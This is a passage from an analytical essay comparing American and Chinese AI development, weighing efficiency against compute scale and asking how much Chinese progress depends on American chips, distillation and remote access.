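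The rival view gives more weight to efficiency. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts contrast American companies, which spend heavily on compute to push performance, with Chinese ones, which accept slightly weaker models to use much less compute. They leave open which approach will do better. Epoch AI's essay also allows that Chinese companies may be aiming for cheap, capable models rather than the frontier. A six-month lag matters little if most customers need only a good model, because a low price can then win the market, but it matters far more if the best model brings most of the profit or speeds up its owner's research.

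The two views differ more on what AI is for than on the facts. Efficiency has kept Chinese models so close to American ones, but limited total compute is why so few people can use them at once. RAND has the better argument on scale, because American companies can adopt an efficient Chinese design and run it on seven times as much hardware.

It is harder to tell how much Chinese progress would survive without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities that come from Chinese chips, talent and data from those that come from smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. They want to know what would happen if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends on the leader's output would slow down too, while one that depends on its own researchers would catch up. The November restrictions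 on remote access will provide some evidence, because they cut off one American source without affecting Chinese talent or factories.
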